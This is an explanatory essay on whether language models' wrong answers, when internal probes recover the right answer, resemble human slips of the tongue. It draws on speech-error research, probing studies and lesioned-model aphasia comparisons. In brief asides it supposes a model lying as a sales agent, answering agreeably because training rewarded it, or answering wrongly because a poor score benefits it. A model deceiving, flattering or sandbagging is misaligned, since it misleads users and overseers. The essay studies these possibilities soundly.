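# Slips of the Tongue and Wrong Answers from Language Models That Encode the Right One

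## The question and what is needed to follow it

A slip of the tongue is an error in which a speaker says something other than what they intended. For example, someone who recognises a dog and means to say "dog" may say "cat". *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025) describes a collection of more than 10,000 English speech errors. It defines a speech error as "an unintended, nonhabitual deviation from a speech plan" and estimates that one occurs at least every 48.5 seconds of talk. About half are sound errors. *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors* (Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues, 2023) classifies 1,094 cases in which one word replaced another. In 245 of them, the two words named members of the same category, as "cat" and "dog" do, and speakers corrected themselves in 88% of those. People do not treat saying "cat" by mistake as a lie or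 as evidence that the speaker cannot tell the animals apart.

Language models make an error that looks similar. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems in which it had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model answered YES to all of them. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal numbers nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

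Those 600 wrong answers might be slips, like "cat", or mistakes, in which the model faithfully outputs a wrong conclusion it reached. They might also be lies. Villuri and colleagues mention the idea of a "lie detector" that would examine a model's computation instead of its words, which can make this explanation tempting. The type of error affects how to fix it, since more training may help a model that lacks the information, but a model that has the information and loses it while producing the answer needs a different fix.

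Researchers already describe such cases with terms from human speech. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a gap between models' internal states and their Yes/No answers to questions about cause and effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports wrong answers to factual questions where the right answer could be decoded from inside the model. Whether these terms fit depends on what happens between the internal state and the answer.

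### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model in the logic experiment has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 28 layers.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the steps a transformer, the standard design for language models, follows. The program first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the list at every position, and a small network then transforms the result. The list at one position after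 one layer is called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, each hidden state has 16,384 numbers.

Hidden states carry context, and they can carry more than one possibility at once. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would refer to the road. A model that works from left to right has not yet reached the last word when it processes "it", so the hidden state there may have aspects of both chicken and road. For the comparison with slips, this means that finding the right answer in a hidden state does not rule out that a wrong one is there too.

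To choose the next token, the program multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by an output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the token's row points in a similar direction to the hidden state. Qwen3-0.6B saves parameters by reusing its input embeddings as these rows.

Logits can be any real numbers, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

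$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2.0 for "dog", 1.5 for "cat" and 0 for "horse". Raising $e$ to each logit gives 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
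|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| cat | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, here "dog", so the same input always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that the usual method is therefore sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, sampling picks "cat" about 35% of the time.

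The last two columns show the effect of temperature, which is the number the program divides every logit by before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the program is less likely to pick the leading token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four tokens, the leading token's probability is 0.95 at temperature 0.1, 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.27 at temperature 10. The program adds the token it picks to the input for the next step, so a wrong word becomes part of the text that the model continues.

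The logit margin is the difference between two logits. Between "dog" and "cat" it is 0.5, and under greedy decoding only its sign affects which of the two words the model produces. Theories of human word production contain a similar quantity. *Error-based learning and lexical competition in word production* describes how preparing to say "dog" also partly activates "cat" and "horse". *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* outlines an account by Nozari and colleagues in which the most active word is selected after a fixed number of steps, and a small difference between the two most active words counts as conflict.

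A model can output a wrong token in two ways. If the wrong token has the highest logit, greedy decoding will produce it on every run. If the right token has the highest logit, random sampling may still pick a wrong one, but most further runs would give the right word. The second case looks more like the speaker's "cat", because the error is occasional. The 1,200 YES answers came from greedy decoding, so they don't fit well with the word "nonhabitual" in Alderete's definition.

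### What a probe measures

All the claims so far about the "right answer inside the model" rest on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. The most common kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as "valid" and a low one as "invalid". Training the probe sets these weights from labeled examples and doesn't change the language model.

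Villuri and colleagues used problems with 30 different logical structures. They trained the probe on 29, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each had been held out once. The probe could not succeed by memorising particular structures.

The score of 0.96 is an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose a probe gives three valid conclusions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invalid ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one, and the valid one scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scored at random would rank half the pairs correctly on average, so the chance level is 0.5.

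Accuracy is a different measure, and its chance level depends on the number of options. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.964 and labelled 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, against a chance level of 50%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer was 73.9% accurate on trials where the model had output a wrong value. This accuracy is lower, but it is about 37 times chance because there were about 50 candidate values.

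An AUC also does not depend on the threshold between YES and NO, so scores can rank cases well and still give useless answers. Adding 10 to all five scores in the small example leaves the AUC at 5/6, but if any score above 1 counts as YES, all five answers are now YES.

A high AUC proves less than the phrase "the model knows" suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can train successful probes on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output, and that hidden states have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are a risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high probe accuracy as evidence that a property can be decoded, which is a weaker claim than that the model uses it. Villuri and colleagues define their terms within these limits. A model "knows" the verdict at a layer to the degree that a linear probe can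 predict it from the hidden state there, and "expresses" it to the degree that an observer can predict it from the answer. By this definition, Qwen3-0.6B knows a good deal about validity but expresses none of it, because its answer never varies and so can't be used to predict the verdict.

Even so, the 0.96 should be discounted somewhat, because a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises and left only the candidate conclusion. Many invalid conclusions were negated versions of true ones and sounded less plausible. Pairs in which the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped provide better evidence. On those pairs, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. Some of what the probe detects therefore does seem to be a judgement about whether the conclusion follows.

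*Causal Tongue-Tie* sets a stricter standard for saying that a model "encodes" the right answer. A probe must recover that answer, and when the researchers change the question to reverse the right answer, the same probe must give the reversed answer. Control probes of the same form, including one that points in a random direction, must stay at chance. This is a sensible standard for claims that the right answer was present, but meeting it does not show that the model would have used that answer.

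### Slip, mistake, ignorance and lie

All four can produce exactly the same word. They differ in what lies behind it.

| Kind of error | First definition | A human case | A model case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An output that departs from what the speaker or system was set to produce, through a failure of execution and not by choice | A speaker means "dog" and says "cat" | "Dog" has the highest logit and the random draw gives "cat" (a candidate, at least) |
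| Mistake | A wrong output that correctly carries out a wrong belief or plan | A walker takes a distant fox for a dog and says "dog" | A model that learned a wrong date from its training text gives that date |
| Ignorance | The information for the right answer is missing, and the answer is a guess or a habit | A pupil who never learned a capital city names one anyway | Qwen3-0.6B answers YES to maze problems that it cannot work out |
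| Lie | A statement that its speaker believes false, made to get someone to believe it | A seller who knows that a dog bites says that it does not | A model set up as a sales agent denies a fault that its internal states mark as real, if a model can believe and intend |

The model behaves the same way in the maze case as in the logic case, but the diagnosis differs. Villuri and colleagues described an ant that starts at a known point and makes a series of moves ("move 3 units left", and so on), and asked whether a stated final position was correct. Each false position was the true end of some other ant's path, so the position alone did not reveal that it was false. With four to six moves, the model again answered YES throughout, but this time the probe reached an AUC of only 0.58. The linear probe therefore gave little evidence that the model had computed the right answer, which it would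 need to have done for its wrong answers to count as slips.

### Four conditions for a slip

The definition of a slip makes several claims at once, and a given case may satisfy some of them and not others. It helps to separate them:

1. The right content was present in the speaker or system.
2. That content was what the speaker or system was set to express.
3. Execution failed somewhere between the content and the output.
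4. The failure served no aim of the speaker or system.

The speaker who says "cat" meets the first two conditions fairly clearly, and the usual evidence is the correction that follows. One podcaster in the corpus said "Professional level, uh professional quality ear buds", and the correction shows that the speaker had the word "quality" and meant to say it. A probe can show that the right answer is present in a model, but not what the model was set to express.

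That condition may be the hardest to apply to a model. The instruction in Qwen3-0.6B's prompt was to say whether each conclusion followed, and answering YES to an invalid conclusion departs from that instruction. But the first stage of training sets a model to predict likely text. If YES is the most likely word after a question of this form, then answering YES does not depart from what that training set the model to do. Someone who calls the answer a slip has to say which standard counts, and why.

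The condition on execution separates slips from mistakes. The walker who calls a fox a dog says the word they chose, but they had already misidentified the animal. For a model, the corresponding question is whether the right answer was last recoverable from a middle layer, the final hidden state, or the logits. The later it was recoverable, the more the error looks like one of execution.

An error that serves an aim is not a slip in the sense meant here, even when the right content was present. For example, a model might answer YES because training rewarded agreement with users, or answer wrongly because a poor score was to its advantage. It can be hard to tell whether a person's error serves an aim, too. Sigmund Freud held that slips express repressed wishes, which would give every "cat" a hidden purpose. Psychologists now think that this explains only a minority of speech errors, but they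 reached that view by studying large numbers of slips, and a single wrong word would not have been enough evidence.

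## How speakers slip, and which of their errors models reproduce

Much of what psychologists know about how people speak comes from slips. Levelt (1993) credits slips with the main outlines of the theory of how speakers find words. If two sounds can trade places, the speaker must have handled them as separate items at some point. If slips never break a certain rule of the language, some process probably applies that rule after the slip. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a language model by checking which human slips it makes.

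### The stages of speaking

The psychologists Merrill Garrett, Willem Levelt and Gary Dell proposed different theories of speech production, but they agree on the rough order of its stages. A speaker starts with a message to convey, which is not yet in words. They then select words that fit the message and build a grammatical frame with slots for nouns, verbs and other word classes. Sound encoding supplies each word's sounds and puts them in order. Articulation then produces the sounds by moving the tongue, lips and jaw.

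In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, Fromkin (1971) drew on more than 600 slips that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted over three years. The table lists some of them by the stage at which each type usually arises.

| Stage | Type of slip | Intended | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word selection | Substitution | I really hate to get up | I really like to get up |
| Word selection | Blend | clarinet or viola | clarinola |
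| Grammatical frame | Word exchange | a computer in our own laboratory | a laboratory in our own computer |
| Sound encoding | Sound exchange | keep a tape | teep a cape |
| Sound encoding | Anticipation | week long race | reek long race |
| Sound encoding | Perseveration | John gave the boy | John gave the goy |

In an anticipation, a speaker says a sound from later in the sentence too early, as when "week" becomes "reek" before "race". In a perseveration, the speaker repeats an earlier sound in a later word, as when "boy" becomes "goy" after "gave".

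The table has no row for the message because an error there, such as taking a fox for a dog, is a mistake, not a slip. It has no row for articulation either, although people do sometimes slur a word. Speakers who recite tongue twisters in their heads also report slips, so these errors can happen without any movement of the mouth.

Garrett's main evidence for a separate grammatical frame was errors such as "she's already trunked two packs", said for "packed two trunks". The stems changed places, but the endings *-ed* and *-s* stayed where they were. This makes sense if the endings belong to the frame and the speaker put the stems into the wrong slots. Another speaker meant to say "they must be too tight for you" but swapped the two pronouns, so the sentence began with "you" and ended with "too tight for them". "They" became "them" in its new place, so the exchange must have happened before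 the pronoun got its final form.

### What Fromkin inferred from slips

Fromkin's main conclusion was that slips follow rules, which is why her title calls them non-anomalous. When words trade places, nouns usually trade with nouns and verbs with verbs. When sounds move, the first consonant of one syllable replaces the first consonant of another, and the result is nearly always a possible sequence of sounds in the speaker's language.

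She also used slips to find the units that speakers work with. One person said "frish gotto" for "fish grotto", moving the r out of *gr*, so *gr* cannot be a single unit. The *ch* sound begins like a t, but it never split in her collection. "Pinch hit" became "pinch hitch", never "pint hish". Some slips moved only one property of a sound. In "glear plue sky", for "clear blue sky", the vocal cords vibrated on the c instead of the b, while the lips and tongue moved correctly.

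Slips like "an arrent curgument", said for "a current argument", show the order of steps in producing speech. The speaker had planned "a", but when the c moved from "current" to "argument", the word after the article began with a vowel, and "a" became "an". The rule for choosing between "a" and "an" must therefore have applied after the sounds moved. The rule can't just reflect difficulty in pronouncing two vowels in a row, because English speakers do that easily in "America is".

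Fromkin proposed that speakers look words up in a mental dictionary with more than one index, including one that groups words by meaning and one that orders them by sound. An error in the meaning index can lead a speaker to say "like" instead of "hate", since the two words differ only in the direction of the desire. An error in the sound index can produce "present" instead of "pressure", which begins with the same sounds. She called this account speculative and oversimplified, but the idea of a sound index helps explain what language models get wrong.

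She pointed out a weakness in her own collection. People miss many slips, and a linguist may hear the kinds she hopes to find. She therefore kept unusual types only if other listeners had heard them or the speaker had corrected them.

### How often people slip

Recordings avoid some of this problem. In *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues searched transcripts of at least 170,000 words of British conversation and found 191 slips. That is about one in 890 words, or one every six minutes at 150 words a minute. Alderete's estimate of one every 48.5 seconds is about one in 120 words at the same speed.

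The British figure is probably too low. Garnham and colleagues had to work from the printed text without the tapes, and they left out anything that could have been a deliberate change of plan. They call their estimate conservative. Even on Alderete's figure, though, speakers say more than 99% of words as they intended.

Of the 191 slips, 86 involved words and 55 involved single sounds, while the rest mostly involved syllables, word endings and phrases. There were 99 substitutions and only two exchanges, so the sound exchanges that made William Spooner famous are rare in ordinary talk. In one substitution, a speaker said "efficient" and then added "trustworthy I meant to say not efficient". A language model could in principle make this common kind of slip, because it too can output one whole word in place of another. It would have more difficulty making a sound exchange such as "teep a cape",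 since it usually produces a common word as a single token rather than assembling it from sounds.

### How noise can make "cat" beat "dog"

Dell explains substitutions by spreading activation. His model has linked units for features of meaning, for words and for sounds. Thinking of a dog activates the features of dogs, which pass some of their activation to words, and the words pass some to their sounds. The links also work in reverse, so active sounds add to the activation of words that contain them. After a fixed number of steps, the model selects the most active word.

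In a simplified version, the activation $a_j$ of unit $j$ at step $t$ is

$$a_j(t) = (1-q)\,a_j(t-1) + w\sum_i a_i(t-1)$$

Here $q$ is the share of its activation that a unit loses at each step, $w$ is the strength of a link, and the sum runs over all units linked to $j$. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.2, and the message gives an activation of 1 to the features "animal", "pet" and "barks". The word "dog" is linked to all three, "cat" to the first two, and "hog" only to "animal". "Log" is linked to none of them, but it shares its last two sounds with "dog" and "hog".

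After one step, "dog" has an activation of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, "cat" has 0.4 and "hog" has 0.2. At the second step, each word loses half its activation and gains the same amount from the features, so the totals don't change. The words' sounds now become active, and the features get some activation back from the words. At the third step, "dog" keeps 0.3 and receives 0.262 from its features and 0.088 from its sounds, which makes 0.650. The table gives the result for each word, with and without the contribution from sounds.

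| Word | Shares with "dog" | Without feedback from sounds | With feedback from sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | everything | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| cat | two features | 0.388 | 0.436 |
| hog | one feature and two sounds | 0.198 | 0.270 |
| log | two sounds | 0 | 0.064 |

"Dog" has the highest total in both columns, so errors have to come from the random noise that Dell's model adds to the activations. If the noise lowers "dog" by 0.12 and raises "cat" by 0.11, the totals become 0.530 and 0.546, and the model produces "cat". When the noise for each word is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, "cat" beats "dog" in about one attempt in 15. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to about one in 800. "Log" almost never wins at either noise level.

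This meets the conditions for a slip quite well. The right word was active, the message favoured it, and the wrong one was selected only because of noise. On the next attempt the model would probably produce "dog".

Sampling from a language model has the same mathematical form. Drawing a token according to its softmax probability is equivalent to adding a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. So when a model samples "cat" even though "dog" has the higher logit, the noise has outweighed that lead. But the decoding program adds this noise by design, and only after the network has computed the logits, whereas noise in Dell's model can affect every step.

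### Feedback or strict stages

Dell's account is called interactive because later stages can influence earlier ones. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A Theory of Lexical Access in Speech Production*, proposed a staged alternative in which activation does not flow back from sounds to words. The speaker first selects a word, then encodes the sounds of that word only. In the example, the activation of "log" would stay at zero while the speaker chose a word, because the sounds of "dog" would become active only after the choice.

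The theories make different predictions about mixed errors, such as "rat" for "cat", in which the wrong word resembles the right one in both meaning and sound. In the table, feedback from sounds raises "hog" by 36% but "cat" by only 12%. Dell's model therefore predicts more mixed errors than if similar meanings and similar sounds caused errors independently. A staged theory can still explain such an excess if speakers check planned words before saying them, because they are more likely to miss a wrong word that resembles the right one in both ways.

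McMillan, Corley and colleagues (2005), in *Relative contributions of feedback and editing in language production*, compared feedback with this kind of checking. They induced sound exchanges with two methods and found that errors became more likely as the intended and actual words sounded more alike, which they considered easy to explain by feedback. This gives Dell some support, but other experiments point towards checking.

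### Slips in the laboratory

Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay published a method for inducing slips in 1975. Participants silently read a series of word pairs, then at a signal say the last pair aloud as quickly as possible. A series might be "dog bone", "dust ball", "dead bug", "deer back", "doll bed" and "barn door". The words in the first five pairs begin with d and then b, which prepares participants for that order, and some say "darn bore" instead of "barn door".

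The method lets researchers choose what a slip would produce. Exchanging the first sounds of "barn door" gives the real words "darn bore", while exchanging those of "bad goof" gives the nonsense "gad boof". Participants made more exchanges when the result was real words, a pattern psychologists call lexical bias. It also occurs in everyday speech, where sound errors form real words more often than they would by chance.

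Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen, in *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, describe two explanations for why slips form real words more often than nonsense. The first is feedback. The sounds of "darn" activate the word "darn", which then strengthens those sounds, but "gad boof" has no word to strengthen it. The second is that speakers check their planned speech and stop nonsense before they say it.

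The 1975 experiments also varied the other items on the list, and the result favours checking. Participants seemed to suppress nonsense errors only when some of those items were real words. If all of them were nonsense, a nonsense error apparently no longer stood out. Feedback alone does not easily explain this, because the links between words and their sounds should be the same whatever else is on the list. Baars, Motley and Camden (1979), in *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips*, took the earlier laboratory work to have demonstrated that speakers edit their speech before articulating it. Both explanations may be partly right.

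### What the experiments say about Freud

Motley and Baars (1979) used the same method to test Freud's idea that slips reveal hidden wishes. They primed men with something related either to sex or to an electric shock, then gave them word pairs that could slip into phrases about either subject. Researchers in this line of work used pairs such as "lice negs", which can become "nice legs". The men made far more slips that matched the subject they had been primed with.

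This supports part of what Freud said, since a concern unrelated to the task can affect which slip a person makes. But the experimenters had openly induced the concern, so it was not repressed. Ordinary word meanings have a similar effect. Participants were more likely to turn "get one" into "wet gun" if they had just read "damp rifle", and a repressed wish is unlikely to explain that. Spreading activation can explain both results, because anything a person is thinking about raises the activation of related words.

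One of Freud's own examples also came from the ordinary process of filling grammatical slots, whatever the speaker may have wished. *Speech errors* recounts that someone meant to say that another person was powdering "dich" (yourself) with "meiner" (my) puff, but said "mich" (me) and "deiner" (your). The first and second person swapped places, but each pronoun took the grammatical form its slot required, as "them" did in "too tight for them".

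The fourth condition for a slip is that the error served no aim. An error can meet this condition even if a wish helped cause it, because a wish can add to a word's activation without the speaker choosing the word. A speaker who deliberately says an embarrassing word and then pretends it was an accident has not slipped. When Fromkin explained "like" for "hate", she allowed that either a wish or chance could be the cause, and her account did not depend on which it was.

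### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Healthy people slip too rarely to give much data on any single word. People with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke, make similar errors far more often. Researchers have deliberately damaged language models and compared the models' errors with those of people with aphasia.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used results from 278 people with aphasia on the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which people name 175 pictures. Their model was LLaVA 1.6, which accepts both images and text and has 40 layers in its language part. They used only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly.

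To damage the model, the researchers picked one layer and between 10% and 100% of its units, then multiplied each affected weight by 1 plus a random number. The standard deviation of that number ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. Even at 1.1, nearly one in five affected weights changes sign. The researchers tested 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion of units and noise level, each with 50 different sets of random numbers.

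For 97.8% of the patients, at least one run matched the patient's counts in six or more of seven response categories, to within the variation people show when they take the test twice. But each patient was matched with the best of 200,000 runs. In a stricter comparison, the researchers drew only five combinations at random. These matched 34.9% of patients in at least six categories, against 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept the range of each category but ignored how categories go together. When a match required only five categories, the real runs did no better than the artificial profiles. The damaged model seems to share some structure with the patients, but less than the 97.8% figure suggests.

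A formal error, as speech therapists call it, is a real word that resembles the target only in sound, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". Patients made an average of 20.3 formal errors each, compared with 7.3 semantic errors, such as "moth" for "butterfly". In the model, formal errors peaked at about 3.5% of responses when averaged over layers, and at 8.4% for the most susceptible layer. Among patients whose errors were mainly formal, the average was 38%.

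The model made few formal errors, and some of those may not count as formal errors at all. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Pair" for a picture of a pear. The two words sound identical, so a person who said "pair" aloud would have named the picture correctly.

A model could match a patient's totals and still fail on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore checked whether the same pictures caused the same errors. They compared about 37 million naming attempts by the same model with those of 88 patients who had taken the test repeatedly. For each type of response, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often each led to it, once for the patients and once for the model, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

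| Response | Example for "butterfly" | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | table | 0.44 |
| No response | (silence) | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | dragonfly | 0.41 |
| Nonword that resembles the target in sound | flitterfly | 0.35 |
| Semantic error | moth | 0.32 |
| Formal error | buttercup | 0.11 |
| Nonword that does not resemble the target | sassd | 0.08 |

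The researchers had predicted most of this pattern from how the model works. They expected it to share errors of meaning with people, because words with related meanings compete in both, but not formal errors, because it has no stage of sound encoding. Only the values in the last two rows did not differ reliably from zero.

The evidence for the split is weaker than it looks in the table. A correlation of 0.32 means that the rankings share only about 10% of their variation. The margins of error for semantic errors (0.17 to 0.46) and formal errors (about −0.04 to 0.26) overlap. Nonwords that sound like the target also correlated, although a theory based on sounds might have predicted otherwise. The researchers suggest that these nonwords arise on pictures that are hard for both people and the model, but for different reasons. Four smaller models showed correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct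 answers, which doesn't show whether they have the same split between error types.

Still, the shortage of formal errors appears in both the totals and the picture-by-picture comparison. A plausible reason is that speakers can reach words through their sounds as well as their meanings, as Fromkin's two indexes would allow, while a model trained on text has learned which words occur in similar contexts. When damage keeps the model from saying "cat", the closest competitors are words like "dog", which people use in similar sentences. "Mat" sounds like "cat", but spelling gives a model only some, unreliable information about sound, since words like "cough" and "dough" look alike and sound quite different.

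The two studies differ slightly on what the model lacks. Yang and colleagues, in the comparison with 88 patients, say it has no sound encoding at all. The study of 278 patients found that the damaged model readily produced nonwords that sounded like the target, and concluded that the model lacks only a way to find real words by their sound. This narrower claim fits the data better. Both accounts predict that adding a component for speech sounds would lead the model to make more formal errors, which researchers could test.

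According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), Roll and colleagues found that the errors of damaged text models did not resemble human aphasia, and concluded that models and brains are organised in fundamentally different ways. The paper itself reports that earlier ways of damaging models often led to "model scrambles", such as endless repetition and stray brackets, which human experts could tell apart from patients' speech. Its own method searched for attention components whose removal made a classifier label the output as aphasic, and it succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, while an earlier method succeeded in two. Because the search selected for aphasia-like output, its success shows that some damage can produce such output but does not show that damage usually does.

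In all of these comparisons, the damage to LLaVA stays the same throughout the run, which makes it a better model of a lasting impairment than of a slip. The noise in Dell's model is new on each attempt, so the speaker will probably get the word right next time. The intact LLaVA could name the 158 pictures, but this does not show that the damaged one still encoded the right word.

The output probabilities give a hint that the right word may sometimes have been among the damaged model's candidates when it made an error. In the study of 88 patients, the researchers calculated how evenly the model spread its probability over all of its roughly 32,000 tokens, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally likely. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors and 0.83 for nonwords unlike the target. When the model made a semantic error, its probability was still concentrated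 on a limited set of candidates, as one would expect if "dog" and "cat" were competing. Showing that the right word was among them would require checking its probability in each case.

### The pull of probable words

Lexical bias, the tendency of human sound errors to form real words, may have a counterpart in undamaged language models, whose errors can tend towards text that is likely in general. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when the answer was an improbable one, although the decoding steps were the same. A year later, the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

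These systems are old, and their scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The direction of their errors is more interesting, because people have a similar tendency when they choose words. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) studied 773 word substitutions that speakers had corrected in recorded conversations. In one, a speaker who meant "accumulate your sick leave" first said "take" instead of "accumulate". The researchers compared each mistaken word with every other word in a 14,116-word vocabulary and looked for properties that made a word more likely to be the error.

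Words that came out by mistake tended to be common and to resemble the intended word in meaning and sound. They were also more predictable from the words the speaker had just said. Language models choose tokens by the same kind of probability, so people and models share at least part of the tendency towards probable words.

People also showed an effect in the opposite direction. A word was less likely to come out by mistake if it fitted what the speaker was about to say. Upadhye and Futrell measured the fit by how much the later words add to a prediction that already uses the earlier ones:

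$$\log \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier and later words})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words})}$$

One speaker was talking about the old guard of the Soviet government and said "military" first. Both words fit the beginning of the sentence. The rest of the sentence, about the old guard rolling over and disappearing, made "government" about 2.4 times as probable (a score of 0.86) and "military" only about 1.3 times as probable (a score of 0.25).

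The study covers only slips that speakers noticed and corrected, and only those in which the error and the correction belonged to the same word class. It also assumes that the correction was what the speaker had meant all along. Within those limits, the results suggest that a speaker's plan for the rest of a sentence holds back words that merely follow easily from the sentence's beginning.

The comparison with models is weaker on this point. A speaker who says the likely word "take" instead of "accumulate" has made an occasional error, because speakers usually say the word they planned. GPT-4 got most of the improbable sentences wrong, so its errors on them look less like slips than like a habit learned in training. A closer parallel would be an error that goes against something in the model that normally produces the right answer.

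## Competence and performance in speakers and in models

A slip is an error in doing something the speaker can normally do. Anyone who calls an error a slip therefore has to distinguish what the speaker can do from what the speaker does on one occasion. Linguists call the first competence and the second performance.

### Chomsky's distinction

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of their language and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. The two would match only in an idealised speaker who knew the language perfectly and was never affected by memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention or errors. Real speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, and linguists have to work out the underlying rules from it, as children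 do when they learn to talk.

Memory limits show how performance can hide competence. Most people can't at first follow the sentence "The dog that the cat that the girl fed scratched ran away", but with a pencil they can work out that the girl fed the cat, the cat scratched the dog, and the dog ran away. The sentence is hard because the reader has to hold three nouns in memory before reaching the first verb, then match them with the verbs in reverse order. "The girl fed the cat that scratched the dog that ran away" describes the same events and is easy to follow, because each verb soon follows its noun.

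Chomsky held that sentences like the first are grammatical but hardly acceptable, where "acceptable" means natural and immediately clear. The sentence breaks no rule of English. Speakers can add a clause such as "that the girl fed" to a noun, and this sentence does so twice. He attributed the difficulty to finite memory. He also suggested, more tentatively, that listeners find it hard to start analysing a clause before they have finished analysing another of the same type.

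A reader who gives up on the sentence has failed in performance but has not slipped, because the same reader will also have trouble with the next sentence of this kind. Performance failures therefore include much more than slips, and a model's wrong answers could hide its competence without being slips.

Chomsky also separated knowing a rule from being able to report it. Most English speakers couldn't explain why "they" became "them" in "too tight for them", but they make such changes correctly all the time. He warned that speakers' statements about their own knowledge may be wrong. Likewise, a model's answers to researchers' questions about language may not reflect the rules it has learned.

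### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Performance errors can be one-off or regular. Corder (1967), in *The significance of learner's errors*, used this difference to study people learning a second language. Suppose a tired learner says "he goed" once but "he went" for the rest of the conversation, while another learner always says "he goed", "he runned" and "he eated". The second learner is correctly applying a rule of adding *-ed* to every verb. Corder reserved the word "error" for systematic cases like this, since they reveal the learner's current rules, and called the chance cases "mistakes".

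Psychologists who study human error use "mistake" in nearly the opposite way. Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), described a slip as an action the person did not intend. James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), added lapses, or failures of memory, and kept "mistake" for cases where the plan itself was wrong.

| Kind | What goes wrong | In action | In speech |
|---|---|---|---|
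| Slip | The person carries out a good plan wrongly | Pouring coffee into the sugar jar | Saying "cat" for "dog" |
| Lapse | The person forgets part of the plan | Walking into a room and forgetting why | Losing track of how a sentence was going to end |
| Mistake | The plan or the belief behind it is wrong | Following a wrong map exactly | Calling a distant fox a dog |

Many slips come from habit. Someone who means to put dirty clothes in the laundry basket may throw them into the bin beside it, and a typist who means "they" may type "the". Norman called this a capture error because a familiar action takes over from the intended one.

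The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example in *Intention* (1957) that shows why slips and mistakes need different corrections. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the error is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. Anscombe described this as an error of performance and not of judgement. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the error is in the notes.

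A model's wrong answer is like the shopper's error only if the model has a state that works like the shopping list, one that directs its output and that the output can fail to match. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B found a fairly accurate record of whether each conclusion followed, which is more like the detective's notes. It did not show that this record also directed the answer.

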